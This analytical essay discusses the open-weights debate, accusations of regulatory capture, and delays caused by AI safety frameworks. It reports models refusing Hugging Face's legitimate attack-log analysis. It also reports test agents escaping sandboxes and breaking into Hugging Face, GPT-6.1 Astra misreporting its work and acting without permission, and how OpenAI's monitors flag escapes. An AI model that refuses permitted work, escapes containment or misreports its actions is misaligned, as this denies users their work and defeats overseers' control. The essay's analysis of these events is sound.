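Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) gave an early and thorough version of this argument. It responded to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for the most capable models. Many of the white paper's authors had links to OpenAI or Google. Howard argues that a language model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that it will never help a criminal. The only way to be sure, he says, is to keep the model from the public and offer a restricted service, such as ChatGPT.

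People inside the company then have a much more powerful tool than their customers do. They can use the model without its restrictions, retrain it for new tasks and use it to build its successor, so their lead grows. Howard expects everyone who wants power to seek the same access. Rich companies and governments could train their own models, which he estimated in 2023 would cost about $100 million. Criminals could bribe, blackmail or hack their way to a copy of the weights, while everyone else would have only the restricted service.

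Howard would rather give everybody the full model. He thinks that most people will use it to create and protect, and that experts around the world could study the dangers and build defences. He uses the word "Dislightenment" for abandoning the Enlightenment belief that society is safer when ordinary people have education and the vote.

He is right that restricting access gives companies power over other people. OpenAI, for example, decides which security firms get Astra's strongest cyber features. But his argument works best against a rule that requires certainty, and the companies' frameworks only require developers to reduce the risk to a level they consider acceptable. His point about theft also supports stronger security more than it supports publishing the weights.

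Open release may also spread power less evenly than Howard hopes. Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* points out that individuals may be able to run small models, but adapting and running AI on a large scale takes chips and data centres that a few companies control. It names Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Google as the leaders in those markets, and all four have signed the industry's letter in favour of open weights.

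### What the open-weights letter claims

Nvidia's 24 July letter against restricting open models, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), began with 25 signatories. Google and OpenAI signed that weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. PPC Land counted 77 names by 27 July, and Truthout counted more than 270 by 3 August. Anthropic is not on the long list Microsoft later posted, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described Anthropic as the only frontier developer that declined to sign.

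Signing committed these companies to very little. They asked the US government to give start-ups more access to computing power, invest in shared training data and testing tools, and avoid premature restrictions. None of them promised to publish a model, so Google and OpenAI could sign and keep selling mostly closed models.

The signatories argue that closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. The attack on Hugging Face in July supports them. Hugging Face did not know whose model was responsible when it disclosed the attack, and OpenAI announced five days later that its own models had done it (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*). However, publishing weights would not have prevented this, because at least one of the models was still unreleased, and developers of open models also test them privately before publishing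 them. Outside inspectors with access to a company's tests would be a more direct remedy.

The letter also warns that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". In June, Anthropic's customers lost access to its Fable 5 model for a time when the American government forced the company to withdraw it. Anthropic itself argued against that kind of dependence on the government's decisions, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*. Both businesses and criminals could have kept using a model whose weights they had downloaded.

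The signatories concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They respond that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability.

### How Hugging Face used a Chinese model

Hugging Face had run into this problem shortly before the letter appeared. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, it wanted AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack. It first tried leading models through their developers' commercial services, but the analysis required sending them real attack commands and malicious code. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

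Hugging Face then ran Z.AI's open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers. Its agents reconstructed the timeline, identified the credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of days, and that no credentials or attack data left its systems. It did not initially name the models that had refused, but according to Fortune (2026), it identified them in a later report as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said they had "refused a large part of that work".

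The central claim is therefore true, but some accounts gave the Chinese model, GLM-5.2, too much credit. Fortune first reported that Hugging Face had used it to detect the attack. According to Hugging Face, a monitoring system that uses a language model detected the attack, and the company mentions GLM-5.2 only in describing the investigation that followed.

Hugging Face also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. The company makes money from open models, so it has an interest in giving this advice, but the same interest makes its defence of closed models' safeguards more credible.

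David Sacks went further, saying there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). His argument is sensible for reading attack logs. If an open model does the job equally well, a closed model's refusal hinders the investigator and hardly slows the attacker. But the argument is a poor reason to lift the limits on abilities that only the best closed models have.

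A closed developer can also help defenders without publishing anything. Malicious code is the same whether an attacker or a defender submits it, so a filter can't separate the two and the developer has to find out who the customer is, as OpenAI does when it gives selected defenders more access to Astra. But Hugging Face would have had to enrol before the attack, and would still have had to send sensitive data to another company. A small firm might never get approval. An open model is the better tool for defenders in these situations.

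Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that independent tests found leading Chinese open models much easier to jailbreak and hijack than American ones. If an investigator gives one of these Chinese models text written by an attacker, the attacker could use that text to mislead the model.

### Weights are not source code

Howard and the letter's signatories appeal to the history of open-source software, which now runs most of the internet. When a program's code is public, anyone can read it, find a faulty line and propose a correction. Other programmers check the correction, and users install the new version.

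A model's weights are billions of numbers, so a reader can't find a faulty line in them as they might in source code. Researchers who have the weights can study the model's internals, test it without restrictions and retrain it, which is more than a customer of a closed model can do. But they can't yet correct bad behaviour as precisely as a programmer corrects a bug. As Truthout explains, most open-weight releases also lack the complete training code and detailed information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

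Even a good fix to an open model may not reach the people who misuse it. Someone using a model to write malware has no reason to install a version that refuses, unlike someone running a flawed web server, who wants the new version because the flaw exposes them to attack. According to the Centre for Future Generations, thousands of models with their safeguards deliberately removed are already available on Hugging Face.

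In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter about AI, argues that the letter's signatories borrowed safety arguments from open-source software and ignored the ways in which open models are more dangerous. He titled one passage "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". He allows that the benefits might be worth the danger, and admits that models have had to become more capable than he expected before open release was unsafe.

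Like Forlini, Mowshowitz thinks the signatories are following their commercial interests. He quotes a joke that Nvidia, now that it believes in openness, will surely publish the code for CUDA, the proprietary software developers use to program its chips. His suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether the letter is right, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the opposite conclusion.

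The comparison with open-source software works better when people use an open model to find flaws in ordinary programs. A hospital's programmers could run a model on their own code without asking permission, then fix the code in the normal way. The signatories' hope that many teams will find and repair vulnerabilities is much more realistic for programs than for models.

Mowshowitz favours letting outside researchers examine a model's weights without the developer publishing them. The developer would still control who has access, which Howard would dislike, and the weights might leak anyway. Mowshowitz recalls that Meta sent download links for its first Llama model to selected people and lost control of it.

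Howard and Mowshowitz also disagree about which policy would protect people's freedom. Howard thinks governments could enforce limits on AI development only by watching everyone's computers. Mowshowitz expects such surveillance if dangerous models are already on everyone's computers, and argues that withholding them would leave people freer. Both views are guesses about politics, but Mowshowitz's seems better for a model that could help one person kill thousands, because few governments would tolerate that risk. For weaker models, Howard has more reason to fear the restrictions than the harm they would prevent.

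### How quickly can defenders respond?

In cybersecurity, the safety of open models depends largely on how quickly defenders repair their systems. Scott Alexander estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that the best open models are about six months behind the best closed ones, while NDTV's *The Great AI Rift* cites an estimate of four months. Suppose the gap is five months, and a new closed model finds a serious flaw that weaker models had missed. A bank that fixes the flaw within a month finishes four months before attackers can download an equally capable model, but a hospital that takes a year is exposed for seven months.

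If the developer had published the weights immediately, the bank would have been exposed for one month and the hospital for the full year. Keeping the model closed at first therefore helps both, as long as attackers can't jailbreak it and someone uses it to look for flaws and tells the people who need to fix them.

Fixing software flaws has recently become a serious bottleneck. In October 2026, AI tools found a flaw in PHP, a programming language used in about 70 per cent of websites, and less than a month later AI found another in Java. Many websites went offline to fix the PHP flaw, and a rush of security updates contributed to outages at banks and the National Security Agency in November, according to *Why We Shouldn’t Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The institute argues that AI probably prevented worse trouble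 by finding the flaws. That may be true, but when organisations are already struggling to install fixes, giving more people the means to find flaws helps attackers more than defenders.

The risk of biological weapons is a reason to keep dangerous models closed, because defence is much slower than attack. In Anthropic's reply to the letter, Dario Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials. He thinks defending against it would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and distribute covid vaccines. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models did not show that they could give novices this kind of help, so his concern is mainly about later models.

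If criminals could use a benchtop DNA printer to make a dangerous virus, Howard would secure all the printers, which he considers a much smaller and less invasive job than restricting the world's computers. This is a good plan and would make publishing a capable biology model considerably safer, but someone would have to secure the printers before a developer published the model.

Alexander expects open models to cause some disasters but opposes spending political effort on a ban now. He notes that the median death toll of attacks by non-state groups in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents is zero. He argues that AI would make such attacks twice as deadly before it made them a thousand times as deadly, and that governments would act after the first few deaths. But he concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that there may be no small attack to serve as a warning.

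A ban at that point could stop only the release of stronger models. Alexander's approach is therefore reasonable if models become more useful to terrorists in small steps, but not if a single release brings a large jump.

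## Do safety frameworks protect the companies that write them?

Critics who call safety frameworks self-serving usually mean regulatory capture, in which firms shape rules to benefit themselves, often by burdening their rivals. Capture can happen even when many of the people calling for a rule sincerely believe in it.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) how regulation can protect the companies it regulates. In the 1970s he reviewed proposed regulations for the American government and hoped to get rid of the needlessly costly ones. To his surprise, some of the affected industries feared he would succeed.

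Yandle's example is a law that closes bars on Sundays. Baptists make the moral argument for it because they disapprove of drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support it because they make more money when the bars are shut. Officials are content too, because a simple rule is easy to enforce.

Marc Andreessen applied this theory to AI in his June 2023 essay. In his account, the Baptists truly believe AI is dangerous, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from rules that keep out start-ups and open-source competitors. The theory doesn't require the two groups to conspire or anyone to lie.

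The comparison is imperfect because a bootlegger profits by ignoring a law that bars obey, while an AI developer would have to follow the rules it had asked for. Yandle also gives a closer example, in which London's weavers obtained a provision in Magna Carta requiring all cloth woven in the kingdom to match the London standard. The rule put little burden on the Londoners, but weavers elsewhere had to change what they made.

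A safety framework protects the company that wrote it from competition only if rivals must comply with it and compliance costs them proportionally more. Suppose that testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year for a company of any size. That is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 10 per cent for one that earns $200 million. The larger company might willingly pay if the rule drove the smaller one out of business. If the smaller company can ignore the rule, the larger one spends $20 million without gaining a competitive advantage.

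A voluntary framework doesn't meet the first condition. When OpenAI kept Astra's strongest cyber features from most of its customers, its rivals remained free to offer similar ones. A careful company may attract cautious customers, but that is ordinary competition. The accusation of capture holds only if someone later makes other companies follow the framework.

### Sacks's accusation against Anthropic

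In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He thought the company was doing this through state laws, and called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

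Sacks was replying to a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who had just published "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", an essay that described AI as a "real and mysterious creature" rather than a predictable machine. Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said that Anthropic agreed with the administration on many things and had supported California's Senate Bill 53 only because Congress had failed to act. He preferred a single federal standard, with simple rules and thresholds that would protect start-ups.

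Clark makes a good point about start-ups. The Californian law puts its main duties on large developers, including Anthropic, and a company that wanted to crush start-ups would be unlikely to ask lawmakers to spare them those duties. Anthropic was also the only major AI company to support the bill publicly. OpenAI said that it could "live with it", but only after the bill had passed. If the law favoured incumbents, more of them should have wanted it.

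Anthropic has since drafted a federal bill and shared it with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the policy framework behind the bill covers developers of very large models only if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. This would exempt almost every start-up, but not a well-funded challenger with large research costs and few sales. But the hypothetical $20 million would be only 2 per cent of a $1 billion research budget, so it would probably not keep such a company out of the market.

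The suspicion became more reasonable in 2026, when other leading developers also began asking for rules. By July the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each published a plan for a single body to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access, according to The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*. The three companies already had the lawyers and security teams to deal with such a body, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out.

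### "Go ahead" and slow down

In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside each frontier company, the companies to coordinate the pace of development, and countries to cooperate. He committed Anthropic to bringing in outside evaluators immediately. For the coordination between companies, he asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

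Sacks, who had left his White House role by then, replied by telling Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead", in a post that Townhall (2026) quoted. He said the two companies had a duopoly at the frontier, so they could slow the frontier down themselves, and he would support them if their unreleased models were frightening enough. But he told them to stop asking for relief from antitrust law, an approval process for models, and evaluators to police competitors "who aren't even at the frontier".

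Sacks's position is consistent. A company that slows down by itself puts itself at a disadvantage and imposes nothing on anyone else, so it meets neither condition for capture. Once it asks the government to bind its rivals, it might profit from the result. Sacks also thought the companies had selfish reasons to be careful, since customers prefer predictable models and the companies could face huge claims if their products enabled a damaging cyber attack. He concluded that they didn't deserve anything in return for being careful.

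This isn't a reliable test of sincerity, because an honest company might also ask for rules that bind everyone, so that it doesn't lose its lead to a less careful competitor. Sacks answers that nobody else is close enough to take the lead. But Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had rivalled the best American models two months earlier, and Google was also building frontier models.

Sacks said that if OpenAI and Anthropic refused to slow down unconditionally, that would prove they were seeking regulatory capture. Their record on this test is mixed. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra without any new law, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption. Anthropic opened its systems to outside evaluators, but it had already dropped its unconditional promise to pause. In October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported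 that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, well beyond the narrow waiver Amodei had described.

### Would a joint slowdown be a cartel?

Sacks also wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". But such an agreement might break antitrust law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a pact to develop AI more slowly could count as a restriction on output or innovation. Existing legal protections for joint research cover such a pact only in part.

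Within a week, four people who pay for chatbots filed a lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow down, which they said would make their subscriptions less valuable. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but like Sacks, they don't object to a company slowing down by itself. They are not accelerationists, though, as their lead lawyer thinks AI could kill everyone if private deals between companies control its safety.

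Their evidence of a deal looks thin. They rely mainly on a July statement by senior employees about the pressure not to slow down alone, and on the public replies to Amodei's essay from Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's co-founder, Demis Hassabis. All three could agree with the essay without agreeing on what to do about it. Musk's reply was three words long, and Hassabis wrote that the details still needed working through, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

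Specialists cited in Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* disagree about whether a real pact would be legal. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, thinks the companies weakened their own case by emphasising slower development, because competition economists look first at whether a deal reduces output. He thinks they could have proposed joint safety procedures and let any delay follow from those. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that the law already protects such agreements because preventing a catastrophe increases output in the end.

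American officials have been sceptical of an antitrust exemption for AI companies. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want new regulations and an exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He later said that the combination "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

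Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* distinguishes sharing technical information from agreeing on how fast to develop models or when to release them. In 2014 the government assured companies that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. AI developers could share jailbreaks and attack methods in much the same way. But that assurance doesn't necessarily extend to agreements about development speed or release timing, which are the ones Amodei most needs help with.

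A pact to slow AI development might hurt customers without shutting out any rivals. The Townhall column *Trump Smashes the 'Paced' Frontier AI Race* (2026) claims that a slowdown would freeze the competition and prop up a duopoly. Yet if only Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down, their rivals could catch up, just as other oil producers can sell more when a cartel cuts its output. The duopoly would benefit at its rivals' expense only if something slowed those rivals too.

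Cooperation can also make products less safe. The European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars after they worked together on technology for reducing emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI developers that adopted a common standard might similarly agree, openly or not, not to exceed it.

### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could gain more influence over rivals by writing standards together. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with the other two on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the companies hope to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

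*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes plans for the authority, whose name is tentative, to decide how developers should test models before release, how they should report safety incidents and what qualifications outside auditors need. The companies modeled it on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves, but have not announced what enforcement powers it would have.

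FINRA's power comes from the government. American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join it, and a federal agency supervises it. An AI developer could ignore a purely private body unless large customers or insurers insisted on its certificate. Hassabis has proposed a federally supervised body whose reviews would be voluntary at first but could later become mandatory for access to the market.

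The three companies had originally wanted federal supervision. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the White House drafted an order for a joint public-private body, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree within the industry first. Zuckerberg thinks each company should take responsibility for the safety of its own products. But he and Huang may have made the result worse for outsiders, because the three companies could now write the standards with no official to stop them from favouring themselves.

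Meta and many developers of open models would probably not face the first round of evaluations, but the standards could apply to them once their models became capable enough. The new body would set that threshold. Some people in the industry fear that it could become a barrier to entry, particularly for open-model developers with little say in the rules.

The effect of a standard would depend heavily on what it tested. If it required every developer to monitor its users, no open-weight model could pass, however harmless it was, and the rule would resemble the one about London cloth. If it instead required developers to test how much damage an attacker could do with the model, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss, an open developer could pass by showing that an attacker could do little.

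The companies have at least considered people from outside their own circle. Sriram Krishnan, a former Andreessen Horowitz partner who advised the Trump administration on AI, was a candidate for chief executive, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. The possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR. Her appointment would be awkward if she stayed at METR, which evaluates AI companies, because the body would decide who was qualified to audit them.

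### Is METR independent?

Amodei named METR as an example of the evaluators he wanted inside AI companies. Sacks replied that Anthropic should "stop pretending METR is independent", because it was intertwined with the company's investors and staff.

METR takes no money from the companies it evaluates or their employees, though the companies give it free access to their models. It raised $71 million in six months from donors including Schmidt Sciences and the Pew Charitable Trusts, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR*. The writer Kevin Bass claims that some of its funding ultimately depends on Anthropic shares connected to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the claim without verifying it. Moskovitz says his foundation holds all the shares and that he gets no personal benefit from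 them.

The social ties are easier to establish, because METR disclosed them. It said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any power METR has over it.

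Anthropic has since answered part of this criticism. In October it gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic also said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was working with SecureBio and Accenture and had begun talks with several others, including Hugging Face. But Anthropic still chooses its evaluators, and six people are not many for a company of its size.

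If METR were too friendly to Anthropic, the public would suffer from weak oversight, but Anthropic's rivals would be no worse off. They would have reason to worry if METR gained power over them. Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review every developer the law covered. METR staff with friends at Anthropic could then be judging Meta. Letting each developer choose its own evaluator would avoid this but encourage developers to pick a lenient one. It would be better for the department to assign evaluators and apply conflict-of-interest rules like those for accountants.

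### The critics' own interests

The frameworks' opponents have as much at stake as the companies that write them. Technology companies are spending about $700 billion on data centres this year, according to the Townhall column, and much of that money goes to Nvidia for chips. Andreessen Horowitz profits when start-ups can build products cheaply and sell them quickly, but it also owns part of OpenAI, so it would also gain if regulation protected the leading companies.

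Both sides also spend money on politics. Leading the Future, the fund that campaigns against AI regulation, began in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. It soon promised to oppose Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. OpenAI's president funds the campaign against regulation, while the company itself asks Washington for safety standards.

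Yandle's theory fits the opponents of regulation too. Jeremy Howard sincerely believes that open models protect people from concentrated power, and Nvidia sells more chips when more people run those models. Howard could be right even though Nvidia profits from his argument. Bootleggers likewise made money from Sunday closing whether or not drinking was harmful, so their profits were not evidence about whether it was. The danger from AI depends on what models can do, so it can't be judged from a developer's share price.

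Knowing whose interests a rule serves is more useful for deciding which details to check. A rule that burdens rivals without making anyone safer, such as a duty to monitor the users of a harmless open model, deserves suspicion. But a rule can also be too weak because its authors want to avoid being accused of regulatory capture. For example, exempting small developers makes a law look fairer, but a small company could cheaply create a dangerous model by retraining someone else's open weights.

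## How much have the frameworks slowed AI development?

Accelerationists say safety frameworks slow progress. Listing what developers have held back, for how long and why, would test part of that claim.

Estimating how much frameworks have slowed development requires knowing why each delay happened as well as how long it lasted. If a developer holds back a model because it has crossed a capability threshold in its framework, the framework has caused the delay. If a model breaks into another company's computers, most developers would stop to investigate even without a framework. Companies also postpone products that don't work well enough.

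### What developers have held back

The table covers the main cases that Anthropic and OpenAI had made public by November 2026. It leaves out delays that the American government ordered.

| When | What happened | How long it lasted | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 | No known delay | Threshold, as a precaution |
| July 2025 | OpenAI postponed its open-weight model | A few weeks | Safety tests and product quality |
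| 2026 | Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview | Length unclear | Anthropic's own choice, if hacking was the worry |
| July 2026 | OpenAI put an internal model for long tasks back into use with new monitoring | Length unclear | Incidents |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks | Incident |
| Until 28 August 2026 | OpenAI held back its largest reinforcement learning run | Less than six weeks | Incident, and concern about Astra |
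| Summer 2026 | Anthropic paused its riskier training environments | Several weeks | Incidents |
| 7 August to 3 September 2026 | OpenAI slowed Astra's release | At most 27 days | Threshold |
| 20 September to 1 October 2026 | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | 11 days | Incident |
| September 2026 | OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra | Successor came out on 17 November | Misbehaviour in tests |

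Only Opus 4 and Astra are clearly in the table because of a threshold, and in both cases the developer first acted because it couldn't rule out the danger. OpenAI paused internal Astra work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and released the model 27 days later. The true delay was shorter if Astra wasn't ready to sell on 7 August.

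The threshold also held up research inside the company. Astra projects had to move to more isolated computers, and on 18 August many were still waiting. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research first, so other work waited longer. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying of the time needed to meet the new requirements, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads".

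OpenAI paused training over the summer because its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it improved its security. It held back the largest run for longer, citing Astra's hacking ability as a further reason for caution. No threshold formally required that hold, because OpenAI restarted the run four days before it classified Astra as Critical.

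Some of this delay came from having too few safeguards. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI also believes the safeguards in its commercial products at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, using them in the test might have avoided a two-week pause.

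In August, Anthropic disclosed a similar pause, of several weeks, in its higher-risk training environments (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says both companies had reported incidents in which test versions of their models got into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so it could not have required the company to restrict Claude Mythos Preview over hacking concerns.

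In September a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI paused the training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents attack its own defences, and they found several ways out. The tests also uncovered a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Other organisations could then fix the flaw, so the delay also benefited the public.

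### Were the cancelled and postponed models ready?

GPT-6.1 Astra was separate from the models in the September pause. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, but in tests it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted by Mowshowitz. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had improved on "model laziness" but had fallen short on staying within its authority and reporting its work (NDTV Profit's *GPT-6.1 Astra*).

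These safety problems are also faults in the product. A company that asks an agent to update its accounts needs to know which entries the agent changed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the decision was in the "normal course" of business because the model would not have been good for users. No capability threshold seems to have required it, since OpenAI objected to the model's behavior rather than its capabilities.

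The cancellation probably wasted less work than it might seem. OpenAI planned to keep the base model and train it further, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The cancelled model was due in October, so customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for an update, depending on the planned release date.

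OpenAI also delayed its 2025 open-weight model partly for safety and partly to make it better. Altman announced a delay in June, after researchers achieved something "unexpected and quite amazing". He postponed the model again about a week before its planned release to run more safety tests. The head of the team said they also wanted a model they could be proud of in every respect, according to Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*. OpenAI released the model in August as gpt-oss, after testing how dangerous an attacker could make it.

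### Did AI progress slow down?

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Astra scored 167 almost 13 months later, a rise of about 16 points a year. Epoch's estimates of the trend since 2024 are 14 to 15 points a year, so AI progress does not seem to have slowed.

The exact rate depends on the edition of the index. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) lists Astra's score as 166, which would lower the rate to about 15 points a year if GPT-5's score stayed the same.

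The index is also too imprecise to detect delays of this length. At 15 points a year, two weeks of progress amounts to about 0.6 points, and the 27 days before Astra's release to about 1.1. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 164 in Lee's analysis, but its score was 166 by late October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. This two-point change in one model's score is larger than the effect either delay would have had.

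Some effects may not have appeared yet. The largest run that OpenAI held back was for future versions of Astra, so delaying it could not have lowered the score of the Astra released in September. The top score can also keep rising when one company pauses, because its rivals are so close. In October, Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 shared first place, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was just behind.

Even a perfectly accurate index would not show how fast AI would have improved without safeguards. If it would have risen by 20 points a year without them, instead of the recorded 15, then safeguards prevented a quarter of the possible progress. Companies might also have bought enough extra computing power to make up for the time they lost. To separate these effects, researchers would need to compare similar developers with and without safeguards, but nearly all the leading developers have them.

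One of OpenAI's internal figures comes closer to measuring the effect on research. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August, while the largest run was still on hold, the number of experiments per researcher reached its highest level since January 2025. Researchers evidently still had plenty of work. But a company may learn less from many small experiments than from one very large run, and AI agents had taken over much of the troubleshooting, which may have raised the number regardless of the hold.

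### How much does the monitoring cost?

OpenAI's safeguards also use computing power even when no work is paused. Since the summer, the company has monitored all reinforcement learning and tests that let its most capable models use tools. Classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects its staff to pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

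OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing used to run the models on the monitored work. Constantin overstates this as "a fifth of the machine", because the 20 per cent applies only to that work. If it took up a third of a company's computing power, monitoring would add only about 7 per cent to the total. The amount added also varies considerably between tasks.

OpenAI has some evidence that the monitoring works. When OpenAI replayed the record of the Hugging Face attack, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. In the September incident, the system flagged the model's escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today. The replay is weaker evidence because OpenAI already knew about the attack when it built the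 system.

For comparison, experts told Fortune (2026) in early August that the computing needed to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is a small sum for OpenAI, which is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, but it excludes its engineers' time and the harm to Hugging Face.

OpenAI has also stopped its frontier models from using the live internet during training. They use stored copies of web pages instead, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. This may make them worse at using real websites, which change constantly. OpenAI has not set an end date for the restriction.

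### How often do safeguards stop harmless work?

Refusals slow customers down even when a model comes out on schedule. Hugging Face had to switch to a Chinese model when its usual models refused to analyse the attack on its own systems, and Anthropic has stopped several scientists from using its models for sensitive biology. OpenAI wrote that it expected Astra's safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch.

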